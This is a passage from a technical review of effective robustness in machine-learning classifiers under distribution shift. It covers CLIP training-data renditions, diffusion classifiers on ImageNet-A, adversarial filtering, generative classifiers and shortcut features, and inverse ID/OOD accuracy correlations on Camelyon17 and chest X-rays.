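| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The comparison is matched because the models have the same architecture, the same training set size and nearly the same accuracy on natural images. Filtering renditions out of the training set reduced accuracy on renditions by more than half. The classifier's precision was 98% on validation images, so up to about a million of the 57 million images may not have been natural. Removing every rendition could therefore have a slightly larger effect.

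The advantage on natural photographs did not depend on having renditions in the training data. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, models trained on natural images had about as much effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues used ImageNet as the only ID test set, so this result is open to the objection that Shi and colleagues had raised the year before.

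### What a second ID test set can hide

The rendition experiments also show how adding a second ID test set could hide a useful advantage. At least 7.9% of the images in the 200-million-image version of LAION are renditions, so the LAION test set that Shi and colleagues built probably contains some too. Learning to recognize drawings would raise a model's accuracy on that test set, and therefore its predicted accuracy on ImageNet-R. The model's ability to recognize drawings would then not count as robustness.

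The improvement in fit is consistent with this. In the LAION comparison, adding the second test set raised R-squared by 0.77 on ImageNet-R and 0.66 on ImageNet-Sketch, but by only 0.06 on ObjectNet and 0.01 on ImageNet-V2. The lines already fitted better on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2, so there was also less room for improvement.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher who wants to know whether CLIP handles unfamiliar kinds of images better than other models should not give it credit for familiar ones, but someone who needs to classify drawings should count that credit. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M scores 73.5% on ImageNet-R, about twice the 36.1% of a standard ResNet-50, even though its accuracy on ImageNet is lower.

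Shi and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- The method requires knowing what every model trained on. It therefore cannot be applied directly to OpenAI's own CLIP models, whose training data are private, or to most commercial vision-language models of 2025 and 2026.
- It assumes that the two ID test sets are similar to each other compared with the shifted test sets. This is less plausible if one dataset has photographs and the other mostly drawings.
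- The shifted test sets may not be equally unfamiliar to every model, since a web collection can overlap with them.
- Each additional training dataset needs its own test set and more models for the fit.

They also advise against replacing the usual measure when all the models were trained on the same data. Among LAION models tested on ImageNet-V2, the ranking based on both ID test sets tended to reverse the ranking based on the LAION test set alone (rank correlation −0.49). On ImageNet-R, the two rankings mostly agreed (+0.65).

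### Robustness during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make zero-shot models more accurate on ImageNet, but it tends to reduce their effective robustness. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports a significant drop even from training only a new final layer on ImageNet, with CLIP's image network unchanged.

Andreassen and colleagues likewise found that effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 peaked midway through fine-tuning and disappeared by the end, but one network kept some effective robustness on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point.

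The peak was higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pre-training datasets. Fine-tuning on only the hardest examples also raised the peak, but led to lower final accuracy than fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples.

Two models can therefore differ in effective robustness only because their developers stopped training at different points. Comparing saved copies with equal ID accuracy avoids this. Accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted test set was still rising while effective robustness fell, so the higher effective robustness of a copy saved midway through training does not make it a better model.

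Andreassen and colleagues tried to preserve the advantage through the end of fine-tuning. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 while continuing to show it ImageNet images. This kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63% instead of letting it fall to 39%, but did not preserve any more effective robustness. Keeping the original ImageNet classes as the possible answers didn't help, and neither did changing the order of easy and hard examples.

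The multi-ID results suggest a possible reason for the decline. Early in fine-tuning, a network has learned mostly from its pre-training data, so its accuracy on the new task may understate its general ability. As fine-tuning continues, what the network has learned matches the new task better. Andreassen and colleagues did not test this explanation with a second ID test set.

Averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning preserves more of the advantage. Shi and colleagues tested this method, called WiSE-FT, on CLIP models trained on LAION and fine-tuned on ImageNet. With two ID test sets, the mean effective robustness was 4.68 points for WiSE-FT and 2.01 for ordinary fine-tuning. Nearly all of the WiSE-FT robustness came from ImageNet-Sketch (10.2 points) and ImageNet-R (7.4), with less than a point on each of the other two sets.

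Shi and colleagues do not draw a firm conclusion from this remaining advantage, because the training distribution of an average of two models is unclear. Weight averaging is still one of the few methods in their study with a sizable advantage under the stricter control.

### Unusual backgrounds

The usual shifted test sets were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet models, so they may miss CLIP's own weaknesses. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test set called CounterAnimal to look for one of these, reliance on backgrounds. It has about 13,000 photos of 45 kinds of animal, divided into an easy group with common backgrounds and a hard group with less common ones. One CLIP model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass.

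Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to these changes of background. Their main comparison uses the raw drop between the groups, although they report that the findings also hold for effective robustness. Their results include some models that happen to have nearly the same accuracy on the easy photos:

| Model | Training data | Easy photos | Hard photos |
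|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's collection | 73.1% | 56.6% |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN2B, a filtered web collection | 85.0% | 70.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp1B, a filtered web collection | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% |

CLIP is level with the ImageNet model in the first pair, 4.4 points behind in the second and 1.6 behind in the third. The second pair is the most informative because both models also use the same image architecture. Some of the raw drops differ by more than this. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lost 16.5 points and the ImageNet version 10.0, but the two also differed by 12 points on the easy photos.

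Wang and colleagues also chose the photos in a way that put CLIP at a disadvantage. They kept only animals for which one CLIP model's accuracy changed by more than 5 points between backgrounds, then used that model's best and worst backgrounds as the easy and hard groups. ImageNet-A has the same bias against ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues selected photos this way to expose CLIP's weaknesses, and other CLIP models also lost accuracy on the hard photos. But a test set chosen this way cannot show which family is more robust to backgrounds in general.

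Two studies from 2025 questioned whether backgrounds cause the drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* argues that they cannot be the only cause. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, masked groups of image patches to see which most affected a CLIP model's answer. They attributed only 6.2% of its errors on the easy photos and 7.3% on the hard ones to the background. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The hard photos also differed from the easy ones in things like pose.

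The model's error rate was 32.1% on easy photos and 46.6% on hard ones, so background errors affected about 2.0% of easy photos and 3.4% of hard ones. The difference in background errors accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. This estimate depends on how well the masking method identifies the cause of an error, and a background could contribute to an error without being the main influence.

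Agarwal and colleagues also found evidence that backgrounds affect CLIP's accuracy. They used an image generator to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 types of setting. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, but it barely changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. The generator may have altered the objects as well as the backgrounds. The study compared 18 CLIP variants with one another, so it does not show whether CLIP relies on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do.

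*From What to How* (2025) reports a more favorable result for CLIP. CLIP resisted spurious features better than linear classifiers, but had more trouble with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with text in images. Larger CLIP models did better in both respects. Wang and colleagues also found smaller drops in larger models and in models trained on carefully filtered data, but adding more data alone did not reliably help.

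Newer vision-language models connect an image network like CLIP's to a large language model. On CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy dropped by only 8.3 points for MiniGPT-4 and 10.0 for LLaVA-1.5, two early models of this kind. But the models recognized only 48% and 40% of the easy photos, even with just 20 answers to choose from. A small drop is weak evidence of robustness when accuracy starts that low.

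## Image generators used as classifiers

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) used such models to classify images. One model trained only on ImageNet scored 15 to 25 points above the baseline trend on ImageNet-A. Few models fall that far from the trend on this dataset. The model had no such advantage on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet, and the way ImageNet-A was built may explain part of the difference.

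### Classifying by predicting noise

Ordinary classifiers are discriminative, which means that they learn the probability of each label given an image. A generative classifier learns how probable an image is among images with a given label, then applies Bayes' rule:

p(label | image) ∝ p(image | label) × p(label)

If all labels are equally common, the best label is the one that makes the image most probable. A diffusion model cannot compute this probability exactly, but its training objective approximates it. In training, the network receives an image with added noise, together with the label, and has to predict the noise. Li and colleagues turn the same task into a classifier:

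1. Draw some random noise and a noise level, and mix the noise into the image.
2. For each candidate label, give the network the noisy image and that label, and record the squared error of its noise prediction.
3. Repeat with many draws, average the errors for each label, and choose the label with the lowest average.

For a photo of a Great Pyrenees dog, the network should predict the noise slightly better with the label "Great Pyrenees" than with "Samoyed". The error varies much more between draws of noise than between labels, so Li and colleagues use the same draws for every label and compare only the differences in error.

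### A large gain on one test set

The diffusion model in the table learned only from ImageNet, as did the discriminative models.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 256-pixel images | 77.5% | 20.0% | 64.6% | 32.1% |
| Diffusion, 512-pixel images | 79.1% | 30.2% | 66.7% | 33.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 0.0% | 63.2% | 36.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 4.7% | 65.5% | 39.1% |
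| ViT-L/32 | 77.9% | 11.9% | 64.4% | 32.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.2% | 20.8% | 69.6% | 39.9% |

Li and colleagues believed this was the first approach to achieve significant effective robustness without extra data. The claim holds for ImageNet-A, but some augmentation and adversarial training methods had already achieved this on ImageNet-R.

The table also allows a matched comparison, because the 256-pixel diffusion model, ResNet-101 and ViT-L/32 are within 0.4 points of each other on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, the diffusion model leads ResNet-101 by 15.3 points and ViT-L/32 by 8.1. On ObjectNet, it ties with ViT-L/32 and trails ResNet-101 by 7 points.

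Data augmentation does not explain the lead, because the diffusion model was trained with only horizontal flips. Image resolution may matter more, since going from 256 to 512 pixels added 1.6 points on ImageNet and 10.2 on ImageNet-A.

### A test set built from one model's errors

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A by adversarial filtering, keeping only examples that a chosen model gets wrong. They downloaded photos for 200 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photo. They deleted a photo if any crop was classified correctly or either network gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often each type of confusion could appear and picked clear photos by hand. For dragonflies, the ResNet-50 filter cut 81,413 downloaded photos to 8,925,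 and the final selection kept 80. The full set has 7,500 photos, and the team estimates that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

The filter makes the baseline trend bend at ResNet-50's accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Above that accuracy, each additional point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

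Such a steep trend magnifies small errors in ID accuracy. Li and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy on 10,000 photos to save computation. If a fifth of those photos came from the 200 ImageNet-A classes, the standard error of ID accuracy on these classes would be about 0.6 points, which would shift predicted ImageNet-A accuracy by about 5 points. An error of that size is too small to explain a gap of 15 to 25 points, but it makes the size of the gap uncertain.

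A small change in method also affected accuracy much more on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet. When Li and colleagues scored the 512-pixel model's noise predictions by absolute error instead of squared error, its accuracy fell by 3.5 points on ImageNet and by 17 points on ImageNet-A.

### Can filtering alone create the advantage?

Filtering can favor a model simply because its mistakes differ from ResNet-50's. Suppose ResNet-50 and two other models each classify 90 of 100 photos correctly. One of the other models makes nearly the same mistakes as ResNet-50 and gets only 2 of ResNet-50's 10 failures right. The other model's mistakes are unrelated to ResNet-50's, so it gets 9 of the 10 right. On a test set of those 10 photos, the two models score 20% and 90%, although their ID accuracy is equal and there is no distribution shift.

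Li and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may do better on ImageNet-A because its predictions are less correlated with ResNet-50's. The three matched models fit this explanation, since ResNet-101, the closest in design to ResNet-50, scores lowest on ImageNet-A and the diffusion model scores highest.

Language models provide stronger evidence. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four language test sets with each of 18 different models. A tested model usually fell several places in the ranking, and never rose, when it came from the same pretrained model as the filter. The ranking of the other models also changed with the filter. Some of that change was noise, because the strongest filters left every model with similarly low scores on two of the test sets.

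However, unusual training does not guarantee a high score on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-50 on photos of scenes, which other researchers had found produces different internal features, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. It scored 1.56%, compared with 2.17% for a newly trained ordinary ResNet-50. ImageNet-A's photos were also hard for models with other designs, so the test measures some weaknesses that many models share.

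Three tests could separate the effect of filtering from real robustness:

- **Filter ImageNet itself.** ResNet-50 misclassified about 2,300 of the 10,000 ImageNet photos that Li and colleagues used. These photos involve no distribution shift, so if the diffusion model beats ViT-L/32 on them by a wide margin, filtering alone can produce a lead.
- **Change the filter.** Researchers could rebuild ImageNet-A from the same downloads with a vision transformer as the filter, and again with the diffusion model. An advantage that depends on the filter is not general robustness.
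- **Remove the filter.** A random sample of the downloads, with checked labels, would keep the shift to new websites without favoring any model.

ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet come closest to the third test because their makers did not select photos based on ResNet-50's errors. The lack of an advantage on these datasets suggests that filtering explains at least part of the ImageNet-A result. But the datasets also involve different shifts, so this evidence is not conclusive.

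### Shortcut features

Later work tested generative classifiers on data with spurious features, also called shortcuts. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) argues that a discriminative classifier can fit most of its training data with a shortcut and then has little left to learn from those examples. A generative classifier has to model the whole input, so it keeps learning about other features too.

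They compared the two approaches on four image benchmarks and one text benchmark, CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments. The shifted score is accuracy on the worst-performing group, except for Camelyon17, where it is accuracy on data from a new source. For FMoW, the worst group also comes from a later period.

| Benchmark | Ordinary classifier, ID | Ordinary classifier, shifted | Generative classifier, ID | Generative classifier, shifted | Generative classifier's position |
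|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% | On the trend |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% | On the trend |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% | Above |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% | Above |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% | Possibly above |

Li, Kumar and Pathak controlled for in-distribution (ID) accuracy by plotting many training runs and comparing the trends. The largest gain, 47 points on Waterbirds, is useful for classifying those birds, but it comes with higher ID accuracy and no effective robustness.

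On CelebA and CivilComments, the generative classifier has lower ID accuracy than the ordinary classifier but a higher shifted score, so it would count as more robust under any trend in which shifted score rises with ID accuracy. Its lead over better baselines is smaller. On CelebA, an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of examples from each class reached 94.1% ID accuracy and 68.9% worst-group accuracy, half a point below the generative classifier. On CivilComments, the same method scored 90.1% and 58.1%. Labeling more comments as toxic may also improve a classifier's accuracy on groups of toxic comments, which could explain part of the generative classifier's gain on CivilComments and part of its lower ID accuracy.

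A further experiment on CivilComments kept the transformer's architecture and size fixed and changed only the training objective. Training the model to predict the text from the label gave 79.8% ID accuracy and 61.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 91.4% and 35.7% when it was trained to predict the label from the text. Adding text prediction to the second objective changed little (91.7% and 35.4%), so learning to model text did not by itself improve worst-group accuracy. The experiment did not hold ID accuracy fixed.

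The image comparisons were less closely matched. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 about 26 million, although larger ResNets did little or no better. The diffusion model also used a pretrained component to compress images. Replacing it with a simple method fitted only to each benchmark's data lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%, but raised shifted accuracy on Camelyon17 from 90.8% to 93.8%.

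### When a generative classifier should win

Li, Kumar and Pathak also studied a simple case in which ID accuracy is nearly equal. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and three kinds of feature:

- a core feature, equal to the label plus normal noise with standard deviation σ
- a spurious feature, which agrees with the label 90% of the time
- about a thousand features of pure noise

The discriminative method is logistic regression. The generative one is linear discriminant analysis, which fits a normal distribution to each class and picks the class that makes the example more probable.

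With σ = 0.15, the two methods had similar in-distribution accuracy, but the generative method was much more accurate on examples where the spurious feature was misleading. It gave that feature almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on it until it was trained on thousands. With σ = 0.6, the generative method did worse on both in-distribution and shifted data. Its advantage therefore depends on the core feature being more consistent than the spurious one, and Li, Kumar and Pathak conclude that neither approach is always better.

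### Less favorable results

*CNS-Bench* also tested an ImageNet-trained diffusion classifier on the benchmark's snow and cartoon shifts. The classifier's accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 7 for an ordinary vision transformer and 5 for one pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. These drops are not adjusted for ID accuracy. *CNS-Bench* scored noise predictions by absolute error and reports that this performed best, but Li and colleagues had found that it lowered accuracy on ImageNet and all three shifted sets.

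In *Generative or Discriminative*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of text classifier from scratch on nine datasets. They deleted or replaced random tokens (words or parts of words) until each model's F1 score fell 10% below its own peak. The table gives the share of tokens they had to change, so a higher share means a more robust model.

| Layers | Change to the text | Discriminative encoder | Generative, word by word | Generative, text diffusion |
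|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Deletion | 51.1% | 37.8% | 54.4% |
| 12 | Replacement | 32.2% | 28.9% | 35.6% |
| 6 | Deletion | 47.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| 6 | Replacement | 37.8% | 30.0% | 34.4% |

The word-by-word model, the type Li, Kumar and Pathak used for text, was less robust than the encoder in every row. The diffusion model was more robust than the encoder in three of the four rows. Kasa and colleagues tested random noise, not distribution shift, and measuring each model against its own peak does not control for ID accuracy. Their results therefore do not contradict the findings on shortcuts, but they show that being generative does not make a classifier robust to every kind of change.

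### The cost of classifying an image

An ordinary classifier runs its network once per image. The ImageNet diffusion classifier of Li and colleagues ran its network 250 times for each of 1,000 labels, or 250,000 times per image. They also tried Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, with a method that drops unlikely labels early. This still took about 100,000 runs and 1,000 seconds per ImageNet photo on one graphics card. Using a small CLIP model to narrow the choice to 20 labels cut the time to 150 seconds and raised accuracy from 61.4% to 62.6%.

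Classification takes less compute when there are few labels. Li, Kumar and Pathak used 200 runs per image on the two-label image benchmarks, and their text classifier runs once per label. Training each of their diffusion models took about three days on one graphics card.

The compute that diffusion classifiers need also limits the evidence on their robustness. *CNS-Bench* tested its diffusion classifier on only part of its data for this reason, and the ImageNet-A result comes from two versions of one model. Using diffusion models only during training takes less compute. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) does this to make ordinary classifiers more resistant to adversarial attacks, without adding computation when they classify an image.

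## Medical images and other data where the line fails

Camelyon17 consists of small image patches from lymph node slides, and the task is to decide whether a patch contains breast cancer that has spread. Researchers train models on slides from three hospitals and test them on slides from another, where staining and imaging methods differ. ID accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy at the new hospital. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% there.

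On some other data, the problem is different: OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. Effective robustness is hard to interpret in both situations.

### One network, ten random seeds

*WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes Camelyon17, reports results for one network trained ten times with only the random seed changed. Accuracy varied little on held-out patches from the training hospitals, but had a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the test hospital. The difference between two runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 9 points (6.4 × √2). Even with ten runs per model, the difference between two models' average accuracies has a standard error of about 2.9 points. Because of this variability, the WILDS team asks for ten runs on Camelyon17 and only three on its other datasets.

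Miller and colleagues still found large differences after averaging each model over ten runs, so random seeds do not fully explain the variation. Pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it. Miller and colleagues also suggest that similarity between patches may contribute. Patches from the same slide or hospital look alike, so a model may get many of them right or wrong together, and the test set then behaves like a much smaller one.

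*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats the variation as evidence of underspecification, meaning the training data allow many solutions that work equally well in distribution but differently elsewhere. In its experiments with deliberately varied models, ID accuracy was not correlated with accuracy at either of two unseen hospitals.

### How a spurious feature reverses the trend

Li, Kumar and Pathak note that the way a laboratory stains its slides can be a spurious feature. It may raise a model's accuracy at the training hospitals and lower it elsewhere.

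Suppose that cell shape gives the right answer for 85% of patches at every hospital, while staining gives the right answer for 95% of patches at the training hospitals. Each model judges some patches by staining and the rest by cell shape. The table shows the effect on accuracy at two possible new hospitals.

| Share of patches judged by staining | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy if staining is right 40% of the time | OOD accuracy if staining is right 90% of the time |
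|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 90% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 95% | 40% | 90% |

At the first hospital, OOD accuracy drops by 4.5 points for every point of ID accuracy gained. At the second, staining is less reliable than before but still more reliable than cell shape, so ID and OOD accuracy rise together. Whether the line slopes downward therefore depends on both how much the models use the feature and how the feature behaves in the new data.

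Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, prove a similar result for linear regression. Adding a spurious feature to the model lowers its ID error, and raises its OOD error if the feature's reliability changes enough between the two distributions. They consider the theoretical possibility obvious and mainly wanted to find out whether it happens with real data.

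### Retraining the last layer on Camelyon17

Teney and colleagues started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that the WILDS team had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, a linear classifier, from random weights. They used ten seeds and trained for 1 to 10 epochs with each, which gave 100 classifiers per network and 1,000 in total.

They then repeated the process with a method designed to produce diverse classifiers. It trains 24 copies of the last layer at once and minimizes this loss:

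total loss = classification loss + 10 × similarity of the copies' gradients

A copy's gradient measures how strongly its output responds to each feature from the frozen network. When two copies rely on the same features, their gradients point in the same direction, which increases the loss. The method therefore pushes the copies to use different features while still classifying the training patches correctly.

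Among ordinary classifiers built on the same network, longer training usually raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy, but the changes were small, and some were visible only in enlarged plots. The diverse classifiers covered a much wider range. Their OOD accuracy often rose with ID accuracy up to a peak and then fell, although this pattern was clearer for some networks than for others.

The falling part of the plot disappears if researchers sample models in the usual way. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for 10 epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a nearly vertical band. Wenzel and colleagues had seen such bands in a large earlier study and reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

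Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse patterns because they sampled too narrow a set of models. Many of those studies trained every model for the same number of epochs or kept only the version with the best ID accuracy, which discards any model with somewhat lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy. Adding more architectures may not help much, since different architectures often learn similar features.

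The argument is convincing for studies that select models by ID accuracy. It applies less to Miller and colleagues, who tested CIFAR-10 networks after every epoch and found that they fell on the usual line. A wide sample of models can reveal a falling trend on Camelyon17, but this doesn't imply that every dataset has one.

### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues looked for the same pattern on five other datasets, using standard training methods and recording accuracy after every epoch. They report inverse correlations on four of the five, but the strength of the evidence varies:

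- **Preprint abstracts.** The task is to assign each abstract to one of 172 subject categories, and the OOD abstracts come from a different period. There was a clear trade-off, both within each training method and between methods.
- **Waterbirds.** There was also a clear trade-off here, but the dataset is synthetic. Its makers linked each type of bird to a type of background in the training set and removed the link in the test set.
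- **CivilComments.** Fine-tuned language models showed a trade-off between average accuracy and accuracy on the worst-performing group. It was minimal when only a final layer was trained.
- **Yearbook portraits.** The correlation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.
- **Hospital readmissions.** The correlation between ID and OOD scores was mostly positive across methods.

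The count of four out of five is therefore generous, since it seems to include the yearbook portraits. The abstracts are the best new example because the shift is real and the trade-off is clear.

Teney and colleagues say they cannot estimate how common inverse correlations are. They applied the diversity method only to the last layer, because applying it to whole networks would take too much computation. Other methods that build in extra knowledge about the Camelyon17 task have exceeded both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in these experiments, so the trade-off is not a fixed limit.

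### Searching for images that reverse the line

A positive correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy on the whole test set can also hide a negative one on part of it. Suppose three models, from least to most accurate in distribution, classify 5, 6 and 7 of ten OOD images correctly. They might get 3, 5 and 7 right on eight of the images but 2, 1 and 0 right on the other two, where OOD accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises.

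Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to find such images:

1. Train many different models on the ID data. The team trained between 710 and 4,200 per dataset, varying the architecture, pretraining and training settings.
2. Build a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each OOD example. An entry is 1 if the model classifies the example correctly and 0 if it doesn't.
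3. Choose a subset size, S. A model's accuracy on any subset is the average of its entries in the chosen columns.
4. Find the subset of that size for which the correlation between the models' ID accuracy and their subset accuracy, both on the probit scale, is as low as possible.

Trying every subset is impossible, so OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimize:

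correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to the chosen size, and λ sets how strongly it does so.

Models learned to detect whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality using images from four collections, and the OOD images came from a fifth. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 OOD images, but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000. The paper's appendix gives −0.46 for a subset of the same size, so the exact value is uncertain.

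On wildlife photos from a new camera location, the correlation was 0.89 on all 6,122 photos but −0.77 on a selected 1,000. The selected photos included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded ones included clear daylight pictures of bobcats in the center of the frame.

The table gives results for subsets of various sizes. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less than they affect ordinary correlation. The last two columns show the ordinary correlation for subsets of the same size, either chosen at random or made up of the examples that most models got wrong.

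| Data | Subset | All OOD data | Selected subset | Selected subset, by rank | Random subset | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 50,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.83 | −0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 of 52,823 | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, first new hospital | 30,000 of 129,838 | 0.99 | −0.90 | −0.50 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Camelyon17, second new hospital | 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
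| Wildlife photos | 1,000 of 6,122 | 0.89 | −0.77 | −0.22 | 0.89 | −0.24 |
| VLCS, photos from four collections | 800 of 2,656 | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| PACS, sketches | 250 of 3,929 | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The high correlations on the full Camelyon17 sets seem to conflict with the scatter that Miller and colleagues found. The choice of models may explain this, since a correlation tends to be higher when models cover a wide range of ID accuracies, even if OOD accuracy varies a lot among models with similar ID accuracy. The rank correlations on the full sets are lower, at 0.81 for the first hospital and 0.48 for the second, so ID accuracy only loosely predicts how the models rank at the second hospital.

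### Does a searched-for subset prove anything?

Salaudeen and colleagues use several controls to address the objection that a search through tens of thousands of examples will find a surprising subset in almost any data.

The team used 60% of the models to select the examples, 20% to choose the search settings and the last 20% to measure the correlation. The negative correlations therefore hold for models that were not used in the search. On the chest X-rays, the team also put whole architecture families on different sides of the split, such as ResNets on one side and vision transformers on the other. The correlation changed in strength but stayed negative. This is good evidence that the search did not just exploit the quirks of particular models. But the team did not hold out any images, so the split does not show that the pattern would recur in a new set of X-rays.

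The correlation stayed positive in random subsets, so small samples alone do not reverse it. Random subsets don't address the objection about searching, however, because they weren't found by a search. The most-misclassified subsets are a better control, since they test whether the selected examples are just hard or wrongly labeled. Their correlations were mostly near zero or positive, but reached −0.44 for 7,500 chest X-rays and −0.51 for 500 patches from the second Camelyon17 hospital. On VLCS, the correlation for the selected subset (−0.33) hardly differed from that for the most-misclassified one (−0.23), given standard errors of nearly 0.2.

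PACS provides the most direct evidence that OODSelect does not find large inverse subsets in every dataset. The same search found only 250 sketches there, about 6% of the set, with a correlation as low as −0.30. Even this small subset has a positive rank correlation, as does the subset for the second Camelyon17 hospital. The evidence is strongest for the chest X-rays and CivilComments, where both correlations are strongly negative on large subsets.

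A reversed correlation on 77% of the X-rays does not mean that spurious features affect 77% of them. Suppose two models agree on 75% of images, only the stronger is right on 15%, and only the weaker is right on 10%. The stronger model leads by 5 points overall. After removing the 15%, the weaker model leads by about 12 points on the remaining images, even though the two models agree on most of them.

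This example involves no distribution shift, so a reversed subset alone cannot show that a shift caused the reversal. Running OODSelect on held-out ID images would be a useful test. If it found equally large reversed subsets there, the OOD result would be weak evidence about spurious features.

Salaudeen and colleagues also looked for what the selected examples had in common. The chest X-ray subset differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race, the presence of medical devices, and some conditions of the lining around the lungs. These differences could point to spurious features, but they do not show which feature led the models to make errors. AI-generated descriptions for the other image datasets were inconsistent.

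Vision-language models that classified the images zero-shot showed positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00, so the reversal may depend on what models learned from the ID data. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating these correlations as proof of robustness, because neither test set was clearly in-distribution for these models.

The controls make it unlikely that the largest effects are due to chance, but they don't establish the cause. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the conference version that a positive correlation "can be" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples, and in the preprint that it "often" is. The evidence better supports the conference version's more cautious wording.

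### When a benchmark can reveal spurious features

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, work out the conditions under which a distribution shift can show whether a model relies on spurious features. When those conditions hold, ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined have such a correlation, so they call these benchmarks misspecified for this purpose.

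Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many patients in one dataset already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well on this dataset but miss untreated patients. If the OOD test set also contains many treated patients, relying on the tube raises accuracy on both sets, and the benchmark does not reveal the failure on untreated patients. The test set from the second hospital in the staining example is misspecified in the same way.

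A rising line is therefore weak evidence that models ignore spurious features. Noisy scores or a small test set can also weaken a correlation, so a benchmark without a line is not necessarily a good test of whether models rely on those features. A benchmark with a rising line is still useful to someone who expects data like its OOD set, but testing how a model will handle untreated patients requires a test set of untreated patients.

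### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

Label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data, can also reverse the line. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had linked the region to the label. They compared three situations:

- With correct labels, networks that fitted the training data perfectly showed a positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy.
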